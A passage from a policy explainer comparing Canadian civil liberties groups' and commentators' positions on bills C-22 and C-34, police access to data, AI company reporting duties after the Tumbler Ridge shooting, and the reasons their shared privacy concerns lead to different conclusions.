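The CCLA's position falls between those of ICLMG and the Justice Centre. Its director, Howard Sapers, called greater accountability for technology companies "long overdue", but said it should come through clear, targeted rules. He warned that C-34 is so broad that companies may be tempted to "over-comply", which would harm users' privacy and expression. Hannaford predicts that a reporting duty would have the same effect, so at least some supporters of regulation share his concern. The CCLA wants to narrow the bill's definitions and forbid measures that unreasonably limit users' rights.

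BC Policy Solutions, a left-leaning research institute in British Columbia, objects to both new surveillance powers and the lack of AI legislation. In the institute's *A roadmap for building BC’s AI public policy framework* (2026), Véronique Sioufi writes that new federal bills are expanding policing powers that increasingly rely on AI, with no coherent framework to govern them. In January she had called for reclaiming "public data infrastructure" from private companies. She shares Hannaford's concern about surveillance and some of Sanders and Schneier's enthusiasm for public ownership.

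Michael Geist, a law professor Hannaford quotes criticizing C-22, would also accept some regulation. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said OpenAI's high threshold for calling police sounded "quite reasonable" and warned against mandating a lower one, which he compared to requiring Google to monitor and report people's emails. But he wanted companies to publish their standards, and said legislation might be necessary if they refused or if their standards failed Canadians.

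Danielle Giansante favours a legal reporting duty in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, a May post on the website of CIPPIC, the University of Ottawa legal clinic. Giansante points to banks' reporting duties and argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk. The clinic notes that the post does not necessarily reflect its policy. Giansante does not mention Hannaford's report or answer his objection that companies would report too many people.

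| Group or author | Police access to data | Rules for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Centre | Defeat C-22 | Defeat C-34; accept a few narrow rules |
| Canadian Constitution Foundation | Defeat C-22 | No general position found |
| CCLA | Opposes C-22 | Clear, targeted rules |
| ICLMG | Opposes C-22 | Independent regulator and banned uses |
| OpenMedia | Reform C-22 | Stronger regulation |
| BC Policy Solutions | Criticizes new surveillance powers | Laws to protect workers and civil rights |
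| Geist | Opposes C-22's metadata rules and mandatory police reporting | Public standards, by law if necessary |
| Giansante | Require companies to report dangerous users | Enforceable safety standards |

### Why a shared concern about privacy leads to different conclusions

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "regulation". Hannaford usually means laws that make companies collect information and give it to the police, while ICLMG mostly wants laws that stop companies from collecting it. Someone could consistently support a ban on facial recognition databases and oppose a duty to report chatbot users, because both positions limit what the police can learn.

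The groups also disagree about whether private companies protect people from the state. Hannaford writes that a regulated company would still be "one degree removed from the state", and so a partial barrier. ICLMG sees companies as the state's suppliers. Its example is Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet without people's consent and sold a facial recognition service. The RCMP used the service and at first denied it, but a leak in 2020 revealed that it had. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that Clearview had broken privacy law. In that case, stricter control of the company would also have restrained the police.

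The groups also rely on different law. The Justice Centre mainly brings Charter cases, which can be brought against a minister or a police force but not a private business. A worker whose employer monitors them with AI, or a tenant rejected by a private landlord's software, usually has no Charter claim and needs a statute to protect them. Unions and equality groups represent many such people, so they see more risk than the Justice Centre does in leaving AI companies unregulated.

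The groups also differ in how much they trust regulators. Hannaford objects that cabinet would appoint C-34's Digital Safety Commission and that many important rules would come later, without a vote in Parliament. ICLMG shares some of this concern. It wants Parliament to write the key definitions into law, and both chambers to approve the regulator's appointment after the government consults opposition leaders. But ICLMG would also let the government add banned uses by regulation, so that the law could keep up with the technology. Neilson objects to a similar power in C-34.

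Hannaford's May recommendations would limit what data the state can obtain, but they set no rules for how police and intelligence agencies use AI on data they already have. ICLMG's plan would cover that use.
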